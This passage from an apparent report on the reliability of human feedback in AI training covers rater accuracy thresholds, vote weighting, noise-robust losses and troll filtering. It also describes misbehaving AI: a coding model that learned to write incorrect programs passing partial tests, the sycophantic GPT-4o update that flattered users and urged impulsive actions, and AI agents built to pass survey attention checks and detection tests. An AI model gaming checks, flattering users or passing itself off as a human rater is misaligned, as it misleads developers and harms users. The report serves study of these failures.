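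Debate does not help every judge. When Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers two opposing AI analyses of the same sentence, the fact-checkers did no better than people working alone. These fact-checkers could search the web, so they may have needed the arguments less. Among the AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

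*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AI models cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. Bowkis and colleagues object that with methods of this type, some of the smaller points will still be hard to judge, and nobody has a good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are linked. They accept that dividing a question helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Critiques and debates can therefore raise a teacher's accuracy, but the developer still needs an accuracy threshold for teachers who have this help.

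### Dividing the work with an AI rater

Developers can also reserve human teachers for the cases where an AI rater is unsure. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of those judgments that agreed. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. A threshold that required people to match the AI's accuracy would therefore have rejected the average person.

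On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, however, people were more accurate than the AI. A majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the majority vote for these sentences and the AI's answers for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

This arrangement removes the need for a human accuracy threshold on the 85% of sentences that no person judges. On the remaining 15%, people only have to be more accurate than the AI. Their entry test should therefore consist of sentences that are difficult for the AI. The developer also needs gold items among the sentences the AI answers confidently, because the AI doesn't pass those to a person even when it is wrong.

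People did better still when they saw the web pages and quotations that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. In a first comparison on the difficult sentences, this raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. As a result, there was no clear overall gain.

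In a later round, when raters saw only the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the improvement over 89.3%, because the raters came from a pool that had already done similar work. In the final round, more practised raters were right 82.7% of the time on the whole set without help, and the combined system reached 90.3%. By then the evidence made no significant difference, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. A developer should therefore compare helped and unhelped teachers again as the teachers gain experience.

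### Checking answers automatically

When software can verify an answer, for example by running tests on a program, the developer doesn't need a human to judge whether it is correct, so there is no accuracy threshold for a teacher to meet. Training on the full set of tests made Wen and colleagues' model write more correct programs, but rewarding it for passing two tests taught it to write incorrect programs that looked right. An incomplete automatic check can therefore reward wrong answers just as a careless teacher can, and somebody still has to decide whether the tests cover enough.

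Bowkis and colleagues doubt some researchers' hope that training on many checkable tasks will also make models reliable on tasks nobody can check. They suggest that models write well because people can judge writing and have given useful feedback on it, and they see no reason to expect the same where feedback is unreliable. If nobody can evaluate the harder task, the developer cannot measure whether the skill has carried over.

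### A model that outperforms its teacher

A model can sometimes learn to do better than the teacher who labelled its examples, because it already knows much of what it needs from earlier training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small AI models in the role of the weak teacher. They trained a larger model on the small model's labels and measured how much of the gap it closed:

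gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 90% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap between them. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. Training the student to give more weight to its own confident answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's, raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the strongest student.

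This could lower the accuracy that teachers need. It would not remove the threshold, because the labels still have to indicate the right task, and a student that relies on its own confident answers will also keep its confident mistakes. The small models' errors may also be easier to overcome than people's, because a persuasive answer can mislead people in the same way repeatedly.

The results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, which would mean reaching 63% in the example above. Burns and colleagues also did not train a chatbot to maximise the reward model's scores, the stage at which Wen and colleagues' models learned to exploit the remaining errors.

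## What is done with a teacher who falls below the threshold

A developer whose teacher falls below the threshold can retrain the teacher, pass questions to someone else, or give the teacher's answers less weight. More severe responses are to remove the teacher, discard recent answers, or pause training and return the model to an earlier version. A mild response is often enough, because a teacher who is right 75% of the time still provides useful answers if the errors are random. In interactive training, removing a teacher late does not undo all the damage, because the model has already learned from the teacher's answers and what it learned affected the questions that followed.

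### Retraining the teacher or reassigning questions

The right response depends on why the score fell. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting answers from people who have no real opinion on a question, and improving the questions when people form opinions on the spot. If the measurement is faulty, they recommend repairing the task or screening the teachers. They would keep genuine disagreement in the data. In the Pac-Man study, a few added sentences of instruction made volunteers' ratings less useful, and retraining the volunteers would have left those instructions in place.

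Retraining a teacher costs much less than finding a replacement. Suppose it takes 15 practice items and a new 50-question test, which is 65 answers. In the earlier example of an entry test with a pass mark of 40 out of 50, the developer paid for 5,000 answers to admit 26 people, or about 190 per person. Retraining first is therefore cheaper if it succeeds more than about a third of the time. It may not succeed that often. In the study of nine million Mechanical Turk labels, workers who fell below a raised standard tended to leave rather than improve, although nobody had retrained them.

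A developer can also keep the teacher and change which questions they get. Someone who is right on 95% of clear questions and 60% of hard ones can continue with the clear ones while a colleague takes the rest. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) describes software that selects the next question and the next worker together, using estimates of each worker's quality and bias. The better teachers then get more work and a larger share of the hard questions, so they may tire sooner.

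A colleague can check the weaker teacher's work instead of taking it over when checking an answer is quicker than producing it. Drawing an accurate box around an object in a photograph takes several times as long as confirming that a box is right. Kovashka and colleagues report that having one person draw and a few others check therefore costs less than having two people draw. Checking saves no time on preference comparisons, because the checker has to read both replies and compare them again.

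### Giving answers less weight

When several teachers answer the same two-choice question, the developer can count the more accurate teachers' votes more heavily. A teacher with accuracy p deserves the weight

log(p / (1 − p)).

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that a weighted majority vote is the best possible rule when teachers err independently and the developer knows their accuracies. Each teacher's weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the factor by which policy shaping multiplies the odds. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives the rule by comparing the total weight of the teachers on each side. The side with the larger total is more likely to be right.

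With natural logarithms, a teacher with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, one with 75% has 1.10, one with 60% has 0.41 and one with 50% has 0. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the rule reverses the teacher's answers.

Suppose a teacher who is 90% accurate chooses answer A and three teachers who are 60% accurate all choose B. The three have a combined weight of 1.22, which is less than the first teacher's weight. The first teacher's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for A and the other three together give about 3.4 to 1 for B, so the combined odds are about 2.7 to 1 for A, a probability of 73%. Over many questions, the weighted vote of these four teachers is right 90% of the time, compared with 76% for equal votes with ties settled by a coin toss.

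In this group, the three weaker teachers never change the winning answer, but they affect how sure the developer can be of it. If all four agree, the answer is 97% likely to be right, compared with 73% if the three oppose the good teacher. A developer can pass these probabilities to the model or have someone check the doubtful cases. It takes six teachers at 60% to overrule the one at 90%, and all six must agree. Adding twenty teachers at 60% raises the accuracy of the vote from 90% to about 92%.

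Some interactive systems estimate these weights while the agent is learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), the agent learns from several trainers of unknown skill and updates its estimate of each one's reliability as their feedback arrives. According to the paper, these estimates also help the people who manage the system. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) combines good-or-bad judgments from several trainers into a single reward, using an estimate of how likely each trainer's report is to be correct.

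### When a gate is better than weighting

Excluding every teacher below the threshold is a crude form of weighting in which each teacher counts fully or not at all. An 80% threshold excludes a teacher at 79% and keeps one at 81%, although their answers are worth almost the same. Exclusion can still be better than finer weighting when the developer does not know teachers' accuracies well, when teachers share errors, or when answers cost money.

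Weights magnify mistakes in measuring accuracy. A teacher whose true accuracy is 70% has a 12% chance of getting nine out of ten gold items right, which would raise their weight from 0.85 to 2.20. A perfect score is worse because it gives the teacher infinite weight, so they overrule everyone else. The developer can prevent infinite weights by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each score, which gives a perfect ten a weight of 2.40. A gate that admits any teacher who is clearly better than chance needs a much less precise estimate of accuracy.

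Mistakes by the people who write the answer key can distort the weights too. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) considers judges who estimate experts' accuracies but make mistakes themselves. If a judge is right 84% of the time, as OpenAI's researchers may have been on summaries, a teacher who is right 90% of the time scores 77%, and one who is right 60% of the time scores 57%. The formula then gives the better teacher a weight of 1.22 and the weaker one 0.27. Both weights are too low, but the better teacher's falls further, so five of the weaker teachers can overrule the better one, when it should take six.

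Errors do more damage when teachers share them. If six teachers at 60% accuracy always give the same answer, they supply only as much evidence as one. The formula still weights them as six independent teachers, so their combined weight of 2.43 exceeds the good teacher's 2.20. The six then win every disagreement, and the accuracy of the vote drops from 90% to 60%. Excluding them with a gate would have kept it at 90%.

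The third reason is that the developer pays for an answer before weighting it. Suppose a team is 90% accurate, the answers concern different questions, and errors are random. Adding an answer from a teacher who is right 90% of the time is then worth 0.64 of a perfect label, while one from a teacher who is right 60% of the time is worth only 0.04, even at the ideal weight. At equal prices, the same money buys sixteen times as much from the better teacher. Weighting is therefore most useful for answers the developer already has or gets for free, while a gate determines whose answers to buy next.

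### Estimating accuracy without gold items

Both approaches need an estimate of each teacher's accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to get one without an answer key. They were concerned with patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. Developers can now run the method with ready-made software such as Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*. For questions that several teachers have answered, it works as follows:

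1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each teacher with these guesses, recording how often the teacher gives each possible answer for each supposed true answer.
3. Estimate the true answers again, relying more on the teachers who seem more accurate. Store each result as a probability, such as an 80% chance that A is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

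The method records errors separately for each true answer, so it gives more information than a single score. Like kappa, it exposes someone who marks every message as safe, even if their overall accuracy is high.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure. For example, three teachers might be right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time on a large set of two-choice questions, where they err independently and both answers are equally common. They agree with the majority vote 82%, 76% and 76% of the time, and these are the first estimates of their accuracy. The next round gives 78%, 70% and 70%. After eight rounds the estimates are 78%, 64% and 64%, and further rounds bring them slowly closer to the true values.

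The calculation can identify the best teacher from how often the teachers agree. One teacher agrees with each of the other two on 58% of questions, while those two agree with each other on only 52%. If errors are independent, the simplest explanation is that the first teacher is more accurate.

The method fails when most teachers share a mistake. Suppose five teachers compare replies in which the agreeable one is wrong, and three of them always choose it. The majority vote then rates those three as always right and the other two as always wrong. In the next round, the software reverses the two correct teachers' answers and counts them as more evidence for the agreeable reply, and further rounds don't change the result.

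More answers of this kind would not help, because reversing every inferred answer and replacing each accuracy p with 1 − p predicts exactly the same pattern of agreement. The method therefore has to assume that teachers are mostly right. A developer can test this assumption by including a few gold items of the suspect kind and keeping their answers fixed in every round.

### Correcting for errors during training

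The methods so far combine several answers to the same question. Preference training often has only one answer per question, so the developer has to use a loss that allows for teachers' errors. The loss is the formula that measures how badly the model's scores fit the teachers' choices, and training changes the model to reduce it.

One correction subtracts part of the loss for the opposite answer. If the developer knows that a fraction η of the answers are wrong, the corrected loss is

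[(1 − η) × loss for the teacher's answer − η × loss for the opposite answer] / (1 − 2η).

With an error rate of 20%, the teacher's answer gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite answer gets −0.33. If the teacher answers eight of ten similar questions correctly, the correct answers get a total weight of 8 × 1.33 − 2 × 0.33 = 10, and the wrong answers get 2 × 1.33 − 8 × 0.33 = 0. On average, the model gets the same training signal as it would from ten correct answers. According to Nishimori and colleagues, robust DPO adapts this idea to preference data.

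The correction does not restore the information that the errors destroyed. At an error rate of 40%, the weights become 3 and −2, so each answer changes the model much more and chance has a larger effect. This may be why the method did no better than ordinary training at that error rate in the earlier experiment.

The correction by Wang and colleagues instead trains the reward model to predict what a fallible teacher will choose. If the model thinks reply A is 95% likely to be better and the teacher errs 20% of the time, it should expect the teacher to choose A in

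0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%

of cases. A choice of B is then only mildly surprising, which is why contradictory choices have so little influence under this method. The developer could use a different error rate for each teacher, such as 10% for most of the team and 25% for one whose accuracy has fallen. This would reduce the weight of that teacher's answers within training itself.

Nishimori and colleagues use losses that do not require the error rate. In these "symmetric" losses, the penalty for a choice and the penalty for its opposite always add up to the same constant K. The average penalty with noisy answers is then

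(1 − η) × penalty + η × (K − penalty) = (1 − 2η) × penalty + ηK.

Noise shrinks every difference between candidate models by the same factor, so the model that best fits the correct answers still ranks first. Nishimori and colleagues also prove that the trained policy improves on its starting point as long as the reward model ranks the outputs correctly. Like the other corrections, this one cannot fix a shared preference for the wrong kind of reply.

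### Removing a teacher and discarding answers

Removing a teacher stops further harm, but the developer also loses the teacher's future answers on questions they judge well. Testing a replacement takes about 190 answers in the earlier example, and a team of three loses a third of its capacity until the replacement arrives. On questions of value, removal can also change the result, as it did with the majority verdicts on harmful requests in PluriHarms.

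The developer then has to decide how far back to discard the teacher's answers. The point when the running count last stood at zero is a better estimate of when the fall began than the last correct gold answer. A teacher who has fallen to 75% still gets three out of four gold items right, so with 5% gold, the last correct one is usually only a few dozen answers back, while the running count takes about 540 answers to detect the fall. Developers who work in batches can instead discard everything after the last batch that passed inspection.

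Discarding every answer a teacher has given since their accuracy fell can waste useful work. The table shows what a developer gains from 540 answers by a teacher whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 75%, on a large team that is otherwise right 90% of the time. It uses the squared rule, which assumes random errors. The half weight comes from the log-odds formula, which gives a teacher at 75% accuracy half the weight of one at 90%.

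| What the developer does | Extra answers bought | Gain, in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Discards the 540 answers | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps them at full weight | 0 | 86 |
| Keeps them at half weight | 0 | 130 |
| Discards them and has a 90% teacher answer the same questions | 540 | 346 |
| Keeps them at half weight and has a 90% teacher answer 540 new questions | 540 | 475 |

If the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 60%, each answer kept at full weight would cancel about a third of the benefit of a perfect label, so discarding the answers would be better than leaving their weight unchanged. Discarding is also safer when the developer suspects a systematic error, because the calculation no longer holds. A teacher who has started to favour flattering replies may still be right 75% of the time, and giving their answers half weight would only halve the push towards flattery.

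Developers sometimes discard a large share of their data. While building a benchmark for reward models, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (*Omni-Reward*, 2025) discarded 23% of the items because the criteria for judging them were invalid, and another 15% because the preferences conflicted. They kept 3,725 pairs, so they must have discarded roughly 2,000, even though all three annotators were doctoral students with detailed guidelines. A benchmark needs clean answers more than a large number of them, but in training data, conflicting pairs may be close calls from which the model could still learn something.

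### Why late removal is incomplete

Deleting a teacher's answers from storage does not remove what the model learned from them. A system that updates after every answer will already have learned from all 540.

The below-threshold teacher's answers also influenced which questions came next. In Tegen and colleagues' work, for example, wrong labels led support vector machines to select less useful items for labeling. Even when other teachers label those items correctly, their answers can give the model less information than answers to better-chosen questions would have.

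The model's behaviour can also change how the other teachers respond. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) presents experiments in which people's feedback depended on what the agent was currently doing. A trainer might praise a clumsy attempt from an agent that has been failing, but criticise the same attempt once the agent usually does better. If one careless teacher has made the agent worse, a careful colleague may start praising actions they would otherwise have rejected. That praise stays in the data even if the careless teacher's answers are deleted.

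To undo the damage more fully, the developer has to restore a copy of the model from before the teacher's accuracy fell and retrain it without the bad answers. If 40 teachers work at the same speed, the other 39 will have given about 21,000 answers while this one gave 540. Collecting those 21,000 again would rarely make sense, because the developer can reuse them and retraining then takes only computing and time. Comparisons are fairly safe to reuse because they remain true of the outputs that people compared, but approvals of an agent's actions may not be safe to reuse.

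Pausing training prevents further harm while someone investigates, but it delays more answers when the team is larger. If 40 teachers each give 1,000 answers in a five-day week, a one-day pause delays 8,000 answers. That delay is too long a response to a single weak teacher, because the developer can set that teacher's answers aside. A pause makes more sense when many teachers' scores fall together, since the cause may be a faulty instruction or a change in the model.

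### Ordinary users as teachers

Users of a public chatbot can rate its replies without passing any test, so the developer has to judge their reliability from the ratings. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta studied this problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). Their small language model had to learn to recognise unsafe messages from simulated users' labels of "safe" or "unsafe". Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. The standard troll reversed 80% of the labels, a lazy one gave random labels 80% of the time, and a "gaslight" troll supplied only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe.

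To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the remaining part. They then removed individual labels that differed from the model's predictions, every label from users whose labels differed too often, or both. The table gives the resulting error rates on clean test messages, averaged over ten runs. The last row gives the results when the researchers used their own knowledge of who the trolls were.

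| What the developer removes | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Suspicious users and labels | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| All troll data, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Removing both users and labels worked best against standard trolls. Removing only users worked less well because even a standard troll gives some correct labels. But only 54% of the data that the combined method removed against standard trolls was troll data. Even perfect removal left an error rate of 8% instead of 4%, because the model had less data to learn from. When everyone was a helper, filtering did slight harm by rejecting good answers.

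None of the methods did better than ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of such messages. The model used to detect wrong labels had therefore learned the same mistake. The experiment was also small, with about 200 training messages per run and only one round of training. The researchers left open whether errors would grow or correct themselves if a deployed model kept learning from its users.

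Cai and Li, who judge users by how often they prefer the stronger of two models, estimate attentiveness much as Dawid and Skene estimate error rates. Their software alternates between inferring how attentive each user probably is and updating its estimate for the whole population. They tested the method with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, kept the 80% who seemed most attentive, and used their choices for preference training.

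Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version in all four main tests, by between 1 and 6 points. The largest rise was from 58% to 64%. The best cut-off depended on the users. Keeping 80% worked best when most users were attentive, but stricter filtering worked better when more of them were careless. A cut-off copied from another service could therefore discard too much or too little.

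For filtering to help, the two models also have to differ in quality. With two copies of the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although perfect knowledge of who was attentive would have raised it to 67%. Even with different models, the software can learn very little about a user from five comparisons, because luck typically moves a score based on so few by about 20 percentage points. Because Cai and Li simulated attentive users with a reward model, their experiment could not show what happens when real users pay attention but share a preference for flattery.

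### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failed ChatGPT update shows why filtering out careless users is not enough. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model that was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training.

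The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, not the ratings alone, may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial. The company believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI says this probably amplified the shift, but it gives no measurement of how much the ratings contributed.

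Adding a useful signal can make a chatbot give a wrong reply more often than a correct one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agreeable but wrong reply scores 0.2 points lower than a correct one on the main reward signal but 0.4 points higher in user ratings. If the two replies start out equally likely and the penalty weight is 0.1, as in the earlier sycophancy example, a chatbot trained on the main signal alone gives the agreeable reply 12% of the time. This rises to 31% when user ratings have a fifth of the total weight, and to 73% when they have half. Every user could be rating replies sincerely, so a test of attentiveness would not detect the problem.

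OpenAI's final checks had the same weakness as the training signal. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but people who rate agreeable replies highly are likely to favour them in a trial as well. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

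After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours and was possible because the company still had the earlier model. It also removed the rest of the update, including any real improvements.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people come to regret advice that pleased them at first, although long-term satisfaction is still a form of user approval. OpenAI also decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behaviour problems even when trials with users look good. Unlike user ratings, these tests can compare the model's replies with answers OpenAI has settled in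 advance.

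## Teachers who pass the checks without doing the work

A teacher who copies every question into a chatbot may score higher on gold items than one who reads the questions and decides alone. Gold items, repeated questions and agreement checks measure the answers, not how the teacher arrived at them, so a developer who pays for human judgment can get a language model's answers and see only a good score. Other teachers read the questions but deliberately choose the worse answer, or give the answer they think a reviewer wants.

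### Contractors removed from OpenAI projects

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI to do their work. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents for the article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. According to one document, projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three contractors said that people had lost work for using AI, and one said this happened "all the time". One contractor admitted to using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work.

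All three spoke anonymously because they had no permission to talk to the press. Their accounts cannot show how many contractors use AI. Two of them had worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. Mercor told Cox, without giving figures, that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

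One document sets rules for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation, and they may not use AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable. They look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work, and judge by the overall pattern. They must not tell contractors why they suspect them, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily.

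### AI use among crowd workers in 2023

The best measurements of teachers' AI use come from ordinary crowd work and are three years old. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers 1 dollar to summarise a medical abstract. They trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries and on human summaries from before ChatGPT existed, then applied it to 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It labelled 33% to 46% of them as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could have been as low as 20% or as high as 61%.

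A larger study the following month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), found a similar rate on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. It estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI. The researchers then tested ways to prevent this with 720 more people. AI use was about 28% with no precautions and 16% when the researchers asked people directly not to use it and showed the abstract as an image, which made copying harder. A vaguer request to use their own words had little effect.

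Of 31 workers whose work showed strong signs of AI use, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 said they had used it. A developer who relies on a declaration of honesty would miss most of them.

Language models are unusually well suited to summarising, so these rates may not apply to teachers who only have to click on the better of two replies. But developers often ask teachers to explain their choices, partly to check that they are paying attention, and a chatbot can write the explanation. Later figures suggest that the habit has persisted. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which 34% of a Prolific sample reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a more recent pilot study in which 45% of participants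 copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with such a question, though this alone does not prove that they used AI.

### Better scores with less human information

Using AI can raise the score that a gate relies on. In the Prolific study, the summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others. Earlier work had linked keeping key terms to higher ratings from people, so a pass mark based on key terms would have favoured the workers who used AI.

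The AI-written summaries were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27% for the human ones. The task came from a project on what people leave out when they pass information on, so a model's summary is useless to that project even if it is better.

Comparisons of chatbot replies can lose information about human preferences in the same way. A current model may well be more accurate than the teacher on a factual gold item, as Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker was on most sentences, but on a question of taste its choice just replaces the teacher's. Suppose 60% of people prefer a plain reply to a chatty one, but 30% of the teachers pass the question to a model that always picks the chatty one. The plain reply then wins only 42% of the recorded comparisons, so the reward model learns the opposite of what most people want, even though every teacher could have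 a perfect score on the factual gold items.

Teachers who consult the same chatbot share its errors, so a majority vote cannot remove those errors. If the chatbot is related to the model being trained, its answers are likely to repeat mistakes that human teachers could have corrected.

AI feedback is not always worse than human feedback. Developers use it deliberately, and Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all AI use as cheating, since a model's help can benefit some tasks. Secret use is a problem because the developer counts a model's answers as human ones and pays human prices for them. Nobody has shown how much this has harmed a particular model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that the 404 Media report does not prove that OpenAI's systems have got worse.

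### Why reviewers distrust detectors

General-purpose detection software performed poorly in the Mechanical Turk study. GPTZero, the detector named in the OpenAI project's rules, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The researchers also cite a detection rate of 26% for OpenAI's own detector at the time. Their purpose-built classifier was right at least 97% of the time on test summaries, but it needed human answers to the same task from before ChatGPT. For a new task in 2026, a developer would have to collect such answers under supervision.

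Detectors have improved since 2023, but so have the models whose text they must recognise. If a detector wrongly flags just 1% of human-written explanations, an honest contractor who writes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, so the rule about judging the overall pattern makes sense. But people may not be much better than software at recognising AI text. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which people correctly identified AI-written texts only about 40% of the time. When the answer is a single click, there is no writing to examine.

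Shvets proposes looking for labels that are too stable. When three language models repeatedly labelled the Sumerian myths from her study, their labels had kappas of 0.50 to 0.85, far above the expert's. The expert was the only annotator whose labels were much less stable than their segment boundaries in all three myths, so she suggests that a supposedly human annotation looks like a model's if its labels are as stable as its boundaries.

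This check is still an idea to test. The evidence comes from one person and three texts, and the models repeated the task almost immediately, which probably made them look more consistent. On one myth, Gemini's gap between boundaries and labels was almost as large as the expert's. But the finding adds to the case against self-consistency thresholds on interpretive tasks, because someone who copied a model's labels could pass a threshold that the expert fails.

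### AI agents and attention checks

Attention checks catch people who click without reading, a weakness language models do not share. Westwood built an AI agent that completed online surveys in the role of an invented person. It took 20 different attention checks 300 times each and made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. A stricter pass mark would reject attentive people before it rejected the agent. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost of each fake response at five cents.

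Westwood studied surveys, but training projects use similar checks. Community Alignment, for example, used attention tests in which only one of four replies was relevant to the prompt, and these would probably have been easy for his agent.

Other researchers object that passing a check is only part of what a fake participant would have to do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that operate on a survey platform without human involvement. Westwood tested an agent on survey questions, but an agent that ran its own account would also have to build a credible history and get past identity and device checks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, which has a commercial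 interest in the question, and another used to advise the company.

The objection matters less for paid teachers. A contractor can pass every identity check in person and then hand the work to an AI. Fraud by people was also common before capable AI agents existed. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes apparent bots that turned out to be people in other countries filling in surveys for money.

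The newest estimate shows how much platforms differ. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests caught almost no agents, and others wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people. The researchers kept the five best tests, the most effective of which measured how participants typed. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed at least one of the five. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not clearly different from the in-person group, to 41% on a panel drawn from Mechanical Turk.

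Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. The tests may also miss someone who writes most of an answer and gets AI help with the rest. Participants who failed gave the use of AI in surveys an average ethical rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed, so including them made AI use look more acceptable.

In the same study, one expert who had full knowledge of the tests designed an agent that passed every test it attempted. Agents from six experts who did not know the tests failed every time. This supports the rule that reviewers should not reveal what they look for. Zhang and colleagues take some comfort from the cost of the successful agent, which spent 6.23 dollars to complete a survey that paid 1 dollar. But training work can pay much more. International Business Times mentions reported rates above 50 dollars an hour on some OpenAI-related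 assignments. At 50 dollars, the agent's average time of 22.5 minutes would earn almost 19 dollars.

### Choosing the worse answer on purpose

A fourth anonymous contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they tried to sabotage training by choosing outputs at random or picking the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of output.

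The squared rule suggests they were roughly right about one person. Suppose 200 teachers can each identify the better answer 80% of the time, but one of them always picks the answer they think is worse. The data loses about 2% of its value, as much as if four honest teachers had left. If 20 of the 200 did this, the loss would be 36%, compared with 19% if those 20 clicked at random.

A teacher who always reversed their answers would soon fail on gold items, but occasional sabotage is harder to detect. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time but reverses one answer in ten has an accuracy of 74%, which would pass several of the gates described earlier. A saboteur who recognises the gold items can answer those honestly and reverse only the others. They can also concentrate on one kind of question, like the adversary in the earlier example.

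### How gates change behaviour

A teacher whose income depends on a score has a reason to raise it, whether or not this makes the answers more informative. Suppose the pass mark is 85% agreement with reviewers, and a careful teacher disagrees with them on one question in five. The teacher would score 80% and lose the job by answering honestly, but could score 90% and keep it by hiding half of those disagreements. The developer would then see agreement rise but lose answers that might have shown where the reviewers were wrong.

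Unclear rules make this guessing more attractive, because the teacher can't tell which disagreements are safe. In 2026, Bianet, an Istanbul news site, described conditions on one such project. A communications expert it calls Victoria said guidelines kept changing, team leaders rarely answered questions, and colleagues worried that one poorly rated task could end their work. She also said the client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when people ran over. She went from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks, after the project had taken on many more people. These are one worker's claims, and Bianet also says some people do well in this work.

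Such a time limit can penalize careful work. If checking an answer properly takes 12 minutes and the limit is 8, a careful teacher earns nothing, while one who asks a chatbot finishes in time and gets paid. An honest teacher can work faster to meet the limit, but reviewers on OpenAI projects treat very fast work as a sign of AI use.

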